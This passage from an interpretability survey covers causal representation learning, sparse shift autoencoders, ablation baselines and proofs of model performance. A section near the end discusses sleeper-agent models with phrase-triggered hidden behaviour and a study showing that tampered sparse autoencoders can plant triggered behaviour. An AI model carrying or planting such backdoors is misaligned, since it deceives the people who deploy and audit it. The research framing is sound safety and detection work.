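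The limit on how far training moves the weights, Θ, from their starting values, Θ₀, can take the form of a penalty:

λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. If the weights stay within a distance R of their starting values, the bound is roughly proportional to R/√M, where M is the number of training images. Halving R therefore gives about the same bound with a quarter of the images.

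They compared the network with the same design with random starting weights, a fixed scattering transform, and a hybrid that keeps the filters fixed but learns how to combine them. On four image datasets, their network was the most accurate when trained on very few images. With more data, the hybrid overtook it on the dataset least like pure textures. Networks that moved less from their starting weights tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

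These results support using the penalty to learn from little data, but weights that stay close to their starting values can still lose their meaning. In the "and" network, changing the weights by about 0.05 was enough to change whether the causal model was an abstraction of the network. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained filters still look like the wavelets, or ripples, they started as. Interchange interventions on the intermediate results would be a stricter test of whether the weights kept their meaning.

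### Having an AI agent write the weights

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces training with code written by an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5. The agent is given a task and a small transformer with blank weights. It writes code that sets every weight, sees how many of 200 examples the network gets right, and revises the code, typically about 40 times. The agent may not train the network or compute the answer outside it, and a second AI model checks the logs for violations.

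The agent solved all 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Every network scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. The agent usually found a working network early and spent the remaining attempts making it smaller. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights.

The network for the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). This keeps the divisor the same, because any number that divides A and B also divides their difference. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Each step needs only three ReLU units, and the network runs 1,000 steps. That is exactly enough for 999 and 1, but larger numbers can need more, and the tests covered only numbers of up to three digits.

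Language tasks were harder because no exact algorithm exists for them. The networks did better than always giving the most common answer on three of the four tasks, but worse on recognising paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive checks for 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote by hand, and reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not".

To check that people could understand the networks, the researchers had Claude describe each one in at most 200 words, then gave only this description and the task to a fresh copy of Claude, which rebuilt the network. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, and the language ones lost about 1.4 percentage points. The perfect scores are weak evidence that the descriptions were useful, since Claude can solve these tasks without them. Network size is better evidence, because the rebuilt algorithmic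 networks had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, whereas networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

Readable weights also helped the researchers find a problem in a set of brain scans. The agent was writing features of words to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and a standard regression fitted those features to the scans. The score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 that the researchers got from GPT-2 XL. When they read the new features, they found that these recorded only how far into the story each word came. The scans start abnormally high and end abnormally low whatever the story is about, so the features raised the score without modelling language any better, which the score alone would not have shown.

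Networks written this way are interpretable, but they don't help explain existing networks. Mehta and colleagues suggest that an agent could in future write a readable approximation of a trained network. The approximation would need to match the trained network's responses to interventions as well as its outputs.

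## Recovering causal variables from data

Interchange training needs a causal model written in advance. Causal representation learning instead tries to find the variables and the links between them in raw data such as pixels or words.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the problem. Hidden variables S₁ to Sₙ produce an observation X through an unknown function G:

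X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

Each hidden variable in turn depends on its parents and on some random noise, Uᵢ:

Sᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Sᵢ, Uᵢ)

The learner observes only X. If X is a photograph of a finger pushing a cube, the hidden variables might be the positions of the finger and the cube, with a link from the first to the second. These variables are causes in the world, not inside a network. They need not be statistically independent. Forks and knives, for example, usually appear together, but a useful representation would still encode them separately.

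### Why observation alone fails

Suppose two sensors measure the light in a room that has a lamp and a window. Let *z*₁ be the lamp's brightness and *z*₂ the daylight, each measured as a distance from its average, in units that make its variance 1. The two are independent and normally distributed, and the sensors read

sensor 1 = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂

sensor 2 = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂

In short, *x* = A*z*. The first column of A, *a*₁ = (2, 1), is the lamp's effect on the two sensors, and the second, *a*₂ = (1, 2), is the daylight's effect. For normal variables with an average of zero, the covariance matrix describes the data completely. It is the sum of two outer products, where the outer product *aa*ᵀ is the table of every number in *a* multiplied by every number in *a*. Writing each table row by row,

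*a*₁*a*₁ᵀ + *a*₂*a*₂ᵀ = [4, 2; 2, 1] + [1, 2; 2, 4] = [5, 4; 4, 5]

Now define two other variables, *u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2, which amounts to rotating the original pair by 45 degrees. They are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the sensors are equally well described by

sensor 1 = 2.12*u* − 0.71*v*

sensor 2 = 2.12*u* + 0.71*v*

This gives the same covariance matrix, so we could not tell from any number of readings whether the hidden variables are the lamp and the daylight or their sum and difference. Rotating by any other angle also gives the same matrix.

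A rotation of the hidden variables can go undetected when they are normally distributed. If the variables are independent but not normal, and the mixing is linear, a rotation generally does change the distribution of the data. However, Schölkopf and colleagues note that infinitely many solutions fit the same observations when the mixing function G can be any nonlinear function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders. Inserting an invertible step after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder doesn't change the reconstruction error. One solution might have separate units for speech and music, while another blends speech and music in both units.

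Causal links between variables are also hard to recover from observational data. Tests of statistical independence can narrow down which variables cause which, but with only two variables they cannot show which one causes the other.

### What an intervention adds

Suppose someone starts turning the lamp up and down more than usual, so that the variance of *z*₁ rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. The covariance matrix becomes

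4*a*₁*a*₁ᵀ + *a*₂*a*₂ᵀ = [17, 10; 10, 8]

Subtracting the old matrix leaves [12, 6; 6, 3], which is 3*a*₁*a*₁ᵀ. Both rows are multiples of (2, 1), which gives the direction of A's first column. If only *u* had changed, the rows would be multiples of (1, 1), so we can now rule out *u* as the variable that changed.

Dividing the difference by 3 and subtracting the result from the original matrix leaves *a*₂*a*₂ᵀ, which also gives the daylight's direction. With three or more hidden variables, the unchanged ones could still be rotated among themselves. The sign also stays undetermined, because −*a*₁ has the same outer product as *a*₁.

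A sign or a unit of measurement is harmless, as is the order in which the variables appear. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines identifiability, in its most useful form, by the condition

*Z*ⱼ = ψⱼ(*Z*\*π(ⱼ))

Here *Z* holds the learned variables and *Z*\* the true ones, π is a reordering, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In a weaker form, the learner recovers only blocks of variables. For example, it might separate lighting from furniture but leave lamplight and daylight mixed.

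Each kind of extra information leaves something different undetermined.

| Extra information | What the learner relies on | What can stay undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Someone or something changes particular hidden variables | Variables that no intervention separates from the others |
| Paired samples | Only some variables differ within a pair | Variables that never differ, or that always change together |
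| Several environments | The hidden variables behave differently in each, but G stays the same | Behaviour in environments unlike those observed |
| Sparse change over time | Each variable depends on only a few others | Some links, if two connected variables have the same earlier causes |

Schölkopf and colleagues see sparse change as the common idea. They expect a change in the world to affect only a few causal mechanisms at once, even if it alters nearly every pixel of an image.

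Extra environments do not always help. Suppose that in the evening the lamp's average rises by 2 and the daylight's falls by 1, with no change in the variances. The sensors' averages then move by 3 and 0, and the rotated model fits this equally well if *u* rises by 0.71 and *v* falls by 2.12. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of when such data are enough. It also proves that two models that agree on every observed condition agree on a new one only if particular relations between the hidden variables' distributions also hold there.

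### Sparse shift autoencoders

These results concern variables behind photographs or sensor readings, but researchers have started to apply them to the activations of trained language models, with concepts as the hidden variables. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use paired samples. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts (attractiveness, colour and texture) and share two. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the model's activations on the two texts, δ, and learns to rebuild it from a short list of concept changes:

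minimise the average of ‖δ − decode(encode(δ))‖², subject to (average number of nonzero concept changes) ≤ β

In practice the researchers limit the sum of the sizes of the changes, because a count is hard to optimise.

Nobody labels which concepts differ. Taking differences helps because any concept that stays the same within every pair cancels out, so the method does not have to account for everything that a language model represents. It recovers only the concepts that vary, and each one's decoder pattern can then serve to steer the model. The proof needs four assumptions:

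- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- No combination of the varying concepts cancels out in the activations. This limits their number to the size of the activation list, typically a few thousand at most.
- The changes in the data cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

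Sparsity now rules out the rotation. If only the first of two concepts changes, by an amount *s*, the true list of changes is (*s*, 0), which has one nonzero entry. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71*s*, −0.71*s*), which has two. The proof shows that, under the assumptions and with β set to the true average number of nonzero entries, any mixing of the concepts raises the average above β. The concepts can therefore be recovered up to reordering and rescaling.

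Continuous sizes matter because a rotation can also reduce the number of nonzero entries in a list. If both concepts always change by exactly 1, a rotation can turn the true list, (1, 1), into (1.41, 0). Many concepts in text, such as past or present tense, have only a few values, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. The assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the method did work on some two-valued concepts.

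Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues measured recovery by finding the learned unit that correlates best with each known concept and averaging these correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. The first two rows use simple word pairs that the researchers built, and the rest use existing text datasets.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder | Linear probe trained on labels |
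|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and job in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the large advantage on correlated concepts. On real text, the gain over an ordinary sparse autoencoder is small, and a probe trained on labeled data usually does much better. The scores may also be unreliable, since *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every metric of this kind fails in at least one common test setting.

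The method learned a direction from English and French words for occupations, and this direction also steered the model's activations towards French on words for household objects. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on the household words. The theory assumes one unit per varying concept, but in the language model experiments the researchers used as many units as there are activations, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real sentences. When they increased the number of units beyond the number of concepts, the recovery score fell substantially, although steering improved.

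### Links between concepts in a text

Sparse shift autoencoders recover variables but not the links between them. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to recover both by using the order of the words. If *x*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t* and *z*ₜ the list of concepts, their model is

*x*ₜ = A*z*ₜ

*z*ₜ = B₁*z*ₜ₋₁ + B₂*z*ₜ₋₂ + … + M*z*ₜ + noise

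The B matrices represent how concepts at earlier tokens influence those at the current token, and M represents links between concepts at the same token. The model is trained to reconstruct the activations while penalising large noise terms and large entries in B and M. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a normal one, because normal noise would bring back the rotation problem.

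The guarantee requires smooth distributions, an earlier state that affects the present in sufficiently varied ways, and few links. Recovering the links as well as the concepts also requires that no two concepts directly linked at the same token have identical causes at earlier tokens.

On artificial data that follow these equations, the method recovered up to 1,024 hidden variables with a correlation of about 0.9. Earlier methods with similar guarantees allow nonlinear links, so they need far more computing resources, and one ran out of memory above 200 variables.

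Song and colleagues then trained the method on activations from Pythia 160M, looking back up to 20 tokens. In legal text, a concept for "appeals" influenced a later concept for "affirmed", and concepts for nationalities influenced concepts for the nouns that follow them. To check such links, they measured how many standard deviations the coefficient for an expected pair was above zero. For legal text, this was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression fitted to an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features. The penalty on B probably explains part of that gap, because it shrinks most coefficients and so reduces the standard deviation.

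Nobody knows the true links inside Pythia, so the other learned links can't be checked against them. "Affirmed" often follows "appeals" in legal documents, and the method learned that link by observing activations without changing them, so the link may reflect the text rather than the network's computation. Most of the reported examples also use 3,072 concepts for 768 activations, whereas the theory assumes that the activations determine the concepts.

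### Two methods from 2026

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive what a language model's activations contain instead of assuming that they are linear in the concepts. They prove that the final activations are approximately a linear mixture of log P(concept | text), the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text so far. The proof assumes that the vocabulary is varied enough, that the text nearly determines its concepts, and that the concepts' distribution changes little from one possible next token to another.

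A sparse method should not penalise log-probabilities directly. A concept with a probability of 0.99 has a logarithm of −0.01, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of −4.6, so a penalty that pushes values towards zero would push concepts towards being present. Liu and colleagues convert the values to something close to probabilities before applying the penalty.

The theorem describes the mixture but does not give a way to undo it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions produce the same activations, and they use sparsity to choose among them. Across several models, their features had a correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with a classifier's estimates of the log probabilities, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. They justify the classifier's estimates with the same theorem, so the comparison partly assumes the theory it is meant to test. On 113 other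 classification tasks with few training examples, the advantage was not statistically significant.

Guarantees for recovering sparse features are strongest when the features' directions are nearly at right angles. Superposition makes real features overlap, so adding to one also changes the reading of others. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed the network to reduce this overlap. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the dot products between its features' directions, then fixed its decoder and inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They then lightly fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics questions so that it would adapt to the autoencoder.

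The test swapped one first name's feature for another's while the model solved word problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty, and mathematical accuracy stayed about the same. However, the solution to a word problem doesn't depend on the name, so an intervention that changed only the name should have little effect on the arithmetic. Weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on two other measures of interference. These results are also for the adapted model, and the same features may overlap in the original Gemma.

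### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that much interpretability research answers an easier question than the one it appears to answer. They use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a study of why a model refuses harmful requests, the three levels are:

- Association: do some activations predict whether the model refuses?
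- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt that got past the model's defences, would changing them have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Even evidence at the right level may fit several answers, in which case the quantity is not identifiable. The paper asks researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions they can perform, and which alternative explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

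The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on how the recovered variables will be used. A linear classifier works equally well on linearly remixed variables. Steering may only need related concepts to be grouped together, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separate variables.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, researchers compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, such as "encodes" for a result that shows only an effect on the output. This figure depends on how one reads the verbs, because the researchers assigned levels to common ones. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) similarly points out that work on sparse autoencoders assumes, usually without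 stating it, that they find the model's true features and not an arbitrary rotation of them.

Some researchers argue that interpretability doesn't need true variables if its methods succeed on useful tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on one task carries over to a second only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second. That is a good reason to state assumptions, but methods still need tests on new tasks, because nobody can observe a language model's true concepts to check those assumptions.

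### Do the methods isolate known concepts?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this difficulty by creating sentences with known concepts. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how strongly two concepts were correlated, for example by making most science sentences positive. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

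The features looked well separated when measured by correlation. Most responded to a single concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed steady as the concepts became more correlated. Probes trained with labels scored higher until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9.

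Steering, however, was clearly not confined to one concept. For each concept value, such as "positive", the researchers took the feature that tracked it best, set it to five times its maximum, and used a probe on the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. That sum covers seven to nine values, so a score below 1 does not mean that any single side effect was larger than the intended effect. In Pythia, sparse shift autoencoders averaged 0.29 when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated, so the unintended changes together were more than three times the intended one. The best method, a TopK autoencoder, averaged 0.84 in the same setting.

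The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the effect of steering each separately and adding the results.

Sparse shift autoencoders steered poorly here despite their identifiability guarantee. Each of the four concepts takes only a few fixed values, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Another possible reason, mentioned by Mueller and colleagues, is that the features that detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output.

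### Does the network use the variables?

A method can fail on real text because its assumptions are false. Two random sentences may differ in more concepts than the model has activations, and some concepts may never vary separately. If the features are identifiable, two training runs should find the same ones, which can be tested. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary sparse autoencoders fail this test, learning substantially different features from the same data when they start from different random weights. A method could also pass the test by reaching the same wrong answer every time.

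The variables that correctly describe how the data was generated may not be the best ones for explaining a network. Suppose a network adds the two sensor readings to decide whether the room is bright enough for reading. The sum is 3*z*₁ + 3*z*₂, which depends only on the total light, *u*. A method that learns from interventions on the lamp would correctly reject *u* and recover the lamp and the daylight, and both could be decoded from the network's activations. But changing the difference between them, *v*, while keeping *u* fixed has no effect on the network's answer, so *u* is the better variable for explaining this network.

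Only an intervention inside the network can settle this, and the choice of layer also matters. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues steered Gemma by changing the activations of its last layer, and after that layer the model does little more than score the possible next tokens. Their results show that the recovered directions affect which words the model outputs. Testing whether the earlier layers compute with the same concepts would require interventions at those layers, such as interchange interventions on the recovered variables.

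## Whether a rewrite behaves the same on new inputs

A rewrite can explain the original network's answers only on inputs where both models give the same answer. To check this, researchers run both on held-out data, inputs they didn't use to build the rewrite, and measure how much the outputs differ. The result depends heavily on the measure, the data and the point of comparison.

### Measuring agreement

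The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the original and rewritten models give the same top answer. Many papers report accuracy instead, which can hide disagreement. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes replacing all 12 feedforward layers of CLIP's image network with transcoders. Accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the two networks agreed on just 90.2% of answers. Accuracy barely moved because some of the changed answers corrected mistakes and others replaced one wrong answer with another.

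Added loss has a similar weakness, because it compares each model with the text and not with the other model. Suppose the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the rewrite reverses them. If each word turns out to be right half the time, the two models have exactly the same loss, yet they never agree on the most likely word. KL divergence compares the models directly:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

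Here *p* is the original's probability for a token, *q* is the rewrite's, and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example, the sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08. It is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

Researchers can also measure how closely a substitute matches the output of the layer it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates this from how closely the whole model, with the substitutes in place, matches the original. It treats the whole-model comparison as the important one because a replacement model should explain the behaviour on its own.

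The choice of test inputs can matter more than any of this. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the original's top token 98.7% of the time, compared with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary text, because the 98.7% comes from 50 prompts for each stage of one task and the 50% comes from prompts on which the original was right but unsure.

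### How 99.9% agreement can hide a total failure

Suppose one input in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the original refuse to answer, and a rewrite ignores the phrase but otherwise copies the original perfectly. The two agree on 99.9% of inputs but never on those that contain the phrase. If the rewrite's loss is 5 higher on those inputs, its average loss rises by only 0.005, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%. A rewrite that failed on a random input in every thousand would get the same score, but it would almost always handle the phrase correctly.

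A small test may miss the problem completely. There is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of 500 random inputs contains the phrase, and the measured agreement would then be 100%. To be 95% confident that the rewrite disagrees with the original on fewer than one in a thousand inputs, researchers need about 3,000 random inputs without a single disagreement, and that result applies only to inputs from the same source. Testing inputs with the phrase separately would expose the failure, but researchers would have to know about the phrase first.

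### Compared with what?

A rise in loss of 0.1 means little without knowing how much the replaced part mattered. Researchers therefore often compare the rewrite with deleting the part. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a common version of this score:

loss recovered = 1 − (rewrite's loss − original's loss) / (loss after deletion − original's loss)

A rewrite that raises the loss from the original's 3.0 to 3.1 scores 80% if deletion raises the loss to 3.5, and 98% if deletion raises it to 8.0.

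"Deletion" also has several meanings, because later layers always receive some value from the part. Researchers can set it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on a random other input (resampling). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that each method removes information about the current input and may also insert misleading information, so that later layers respond as if to a different input or to a combination of values that never occurred in training.

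To reduce the second kind, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because choosing a value at random amounts to choosing among constants, and none of them does less damage than the best one. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to predict who receives a gift. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as inserting the average and 17.7% as much as resampling. The inserted value therefore caused more of the damage from the usual methods than the missing information did.

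This makes zeroing an easy baseline to beat. Suppose zeroing a layer raises the loss by 0.90, the best constant raises it by 0.10, and a rewrite raises it by 0.09. The rewrite recovers 90% of the loss that zeroing adds but only 10% of the loss that the best constant adds, so it is hardly better than a layer that ignores its input. Paulo and Belrose's layer in English did about as badly as zeroing. Since zero is itself a constant, the best constant does at least as well as zeroing, so the English layer did about as badly as the best constant or worse.

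Zeroing causes a different distortion in tests that keep a few parts of a network and replace the rest. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with GPT-2 small's design and used a lens, a way of reading a network's activations, to find how much each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted token. The table shows the results of removing the components identified with the lens and of keeping only those components.

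| Value given to the replaced parts | Prediction changes when the chosen parts go | Prediction survives when only the chosen parts stay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

The choice hardly affects the removal test, but it determines the result of the other one. In this model, the contributions that push against the predicted token are typically about twenty times as large as the net push towards it. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these opposing contributions, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model. This supports Drori's suspicion that setting unwanted nodes to zero made some circuits in weight-sparse models look more complete than they were.

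Small sets of components can still be enough to produce a prediction. In a separate search, Oskin found sets with a median size of eight, out of 46,080 components, that gave the original model's token when every other component at that position was set to zero. Eight random components never did. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions where keeping no components gave the right token. A similar search needed 16 components when the rest were set to zero and 18 when the rest passed on an estimate of their usual output, so the result does not depend much on zeroing. However, the search uses the known answer at every step, so it cannot predict what the model will do on a new input.

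### When the simplified model matches only familiar data

A rewrite can match the original network closely on some inputs and poorly on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers so that they could control exactly which inputs were familiar.

Their first models learned to close brackets in strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To do this, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The trained models appear to do so in two steps. The first attention layer works out the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer looks for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In the string ( [ ] { }, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The latest opening bracket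 at the current depth of 1 is the round one, so the model should close that.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer. They recorded its queries and keys, which are lists of 32 numbers, on 1,000 training strings. In one version they kept only the few directions along which these lists vary most. In another they replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones, much as Giles and colleagues had divided a network's states into boxes. They ran each simplified model and counted how often its final prediction matched the original model's.

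The simplified model with 4 of the 32 directions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, even when the kinds of bracket differed. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalised worse than it did. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75% right. A simplified version with 8 directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, including on cases that the original got right.

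The strongest directions encode roughly how deep a token is and whether its depth is odd or even. When the simplified model attended to the wrong position, it was usually off by an even number of positions, so it had kept the distinction between odd and even but lost precision about the exact depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this information is enough for simple, familiar strings. Plots of the activations also suggest that the original model uses extra directions for depths above 10. The training strings never went that deep, so a method fitted to them did not need to keep those directions.

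Fitting the simplification to more varied data might therefore help, but probably wouldn't solve the problem completely. The method keeps directions that vary a lot, but a direction that varies little can still determine the answer. If a direction accounts for 1% of the variance but separates two brackets that otherwise look alike, dropping it has almost no effect until both brackets appear in one string.

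A third simplification, which used no data, put all of the second layer's attention on the highest-scoring token. It matched the original well except on strings with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original spreads some attention over other tokens and makes mistakes as a result, so the simplified version overstates how well the original generalises.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time and counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the unseen languages. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. For these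 names, simplifying one head from 64 directions to 16 reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, which requires precise matching. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

The gap did not appear on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. When models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was no gap for new combinations with a known verb and a small one for longer sequences. All the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They warn that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

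Later experiments found similar failures in other kinds of rewrite, such as Drori's pronoun circuits. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) replaced units in a classifier of 10 kinds of object, using images of only five kinds to choose the replacements, and then compared the reduced network's outputs with the original's on a general set of test images. Using more images of the same five kinds did not make up for the missing ones, as the KL divergence from the original was 0.472 with 500 images and 0.480 with 2,000.

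### Rare and triggered behaviour

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a rewrite fitted to ordinary text keeps a behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers already train "sleeper agents", models that behave normally unless a certain phrase appears. They could fit transcoders to such a model on text without the phrase, put them into the network, and check whether the phrase still triggers the hidden behaviour.

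The rewrite may well lose the behaviour, because training shapes a transcoder's features to reduce error on its training text, and a feature that never switches on there reduces none. Friedman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pruning image classifiers mostly harmed performance on a subset of images, which people tended to find harder too. But the rewrite could keep the behaviour if the trigger acts through features that are also needed for ordinary text.

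A local replacement model would reproduce the behaviour in any case, but its error terms might account for most of the trigger's effect, as happened with Lindsey and colleagues' disguised malware request.

The closest experiments address different questions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives early evidence that features in sleeper agents interact in unusual ways, which might help detect these models. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered sparse autoencoder can add triggered behaviour to an unchanged language model with little change in several standard measures of the autoencoder's quality.

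### Exact equivalence

Tests miss inputs that nobody thinks to try, so some researchers prove statements about all possible inputs instead. NN2Rules produces rewrites that match the original network on every input, but only for tiny networks. Some smaller simplifications are also exact. For example, if a ReLU unit's weighted sum is below zero for every permitted input, the unit always outputs zero, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output.

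Vidal and Ferry include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the problems that exact optimisation methods can handle. Many such problems are NP-hard, but particular cases may still be solvable. Solvers for one common type of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. Vidal and Ferry still consider scale an important obstacle.

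### Short proofs of performance

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove that the network itself reaches a certain accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is a valid proof, but a good explanation should allow a shorter one.

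The networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues proved that such a network is right on a full list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other from the original list). This leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs replace more of the network with the explanation, such as the rule that attention depends only on a number's size. These proofs have to assume that anything the explanation leaves out has the worst possible effect.

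| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking the simpler lists takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the network on every input. But a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows up to 787,000 wrong answers, while the average network makes about 13,000. The proof covers rare inputs but does not show which of them fail, and it assumes that all lists are equally likely.

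Worst-case errors grow quickly from one step to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a way to build such proofs from a crosscoder, which rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of sparse features. The error bound for each layer follows from the one before:

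new bound = *K* × old bound + error added at this layer

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 4.0 after four and 36.4 after six, even if the real errors mostly cancel. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound was informative within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole network.

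### A bound on the damage from replacing units

Asiaee bounds the error from replacing some of a network's units with constants, or with weighted sums of the remaining units. When a unit is replaced with a constant, the error comes only from treating a varying output as fixed. Deleting the unit afterwards adds no error. If the constant is 2 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, we can delete the unit and add 6 to the next layer's constant term.

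Let *m* be the original's margin, which is the lead of its highest score over the next highest, and let D be the average square of the largest change in any score. Then, for any positive number ε,

P(the answers differ) ≤ P(*m* ≤ 2ε) + D/ε²

If no score changes by more than ε, the top score falls by at most ε and any rival rises by at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. The answer can therefore change only if the lead was 2ε or less, or if some score changed by more than ε. The probability that some score changes by more than ε is at most D/ε². Suppose D is 0.01 and the lead is 1 or less on 3% of inputs. With ε = 0.5, the answers differ on at most 3% + 4% = 7% of inputs.

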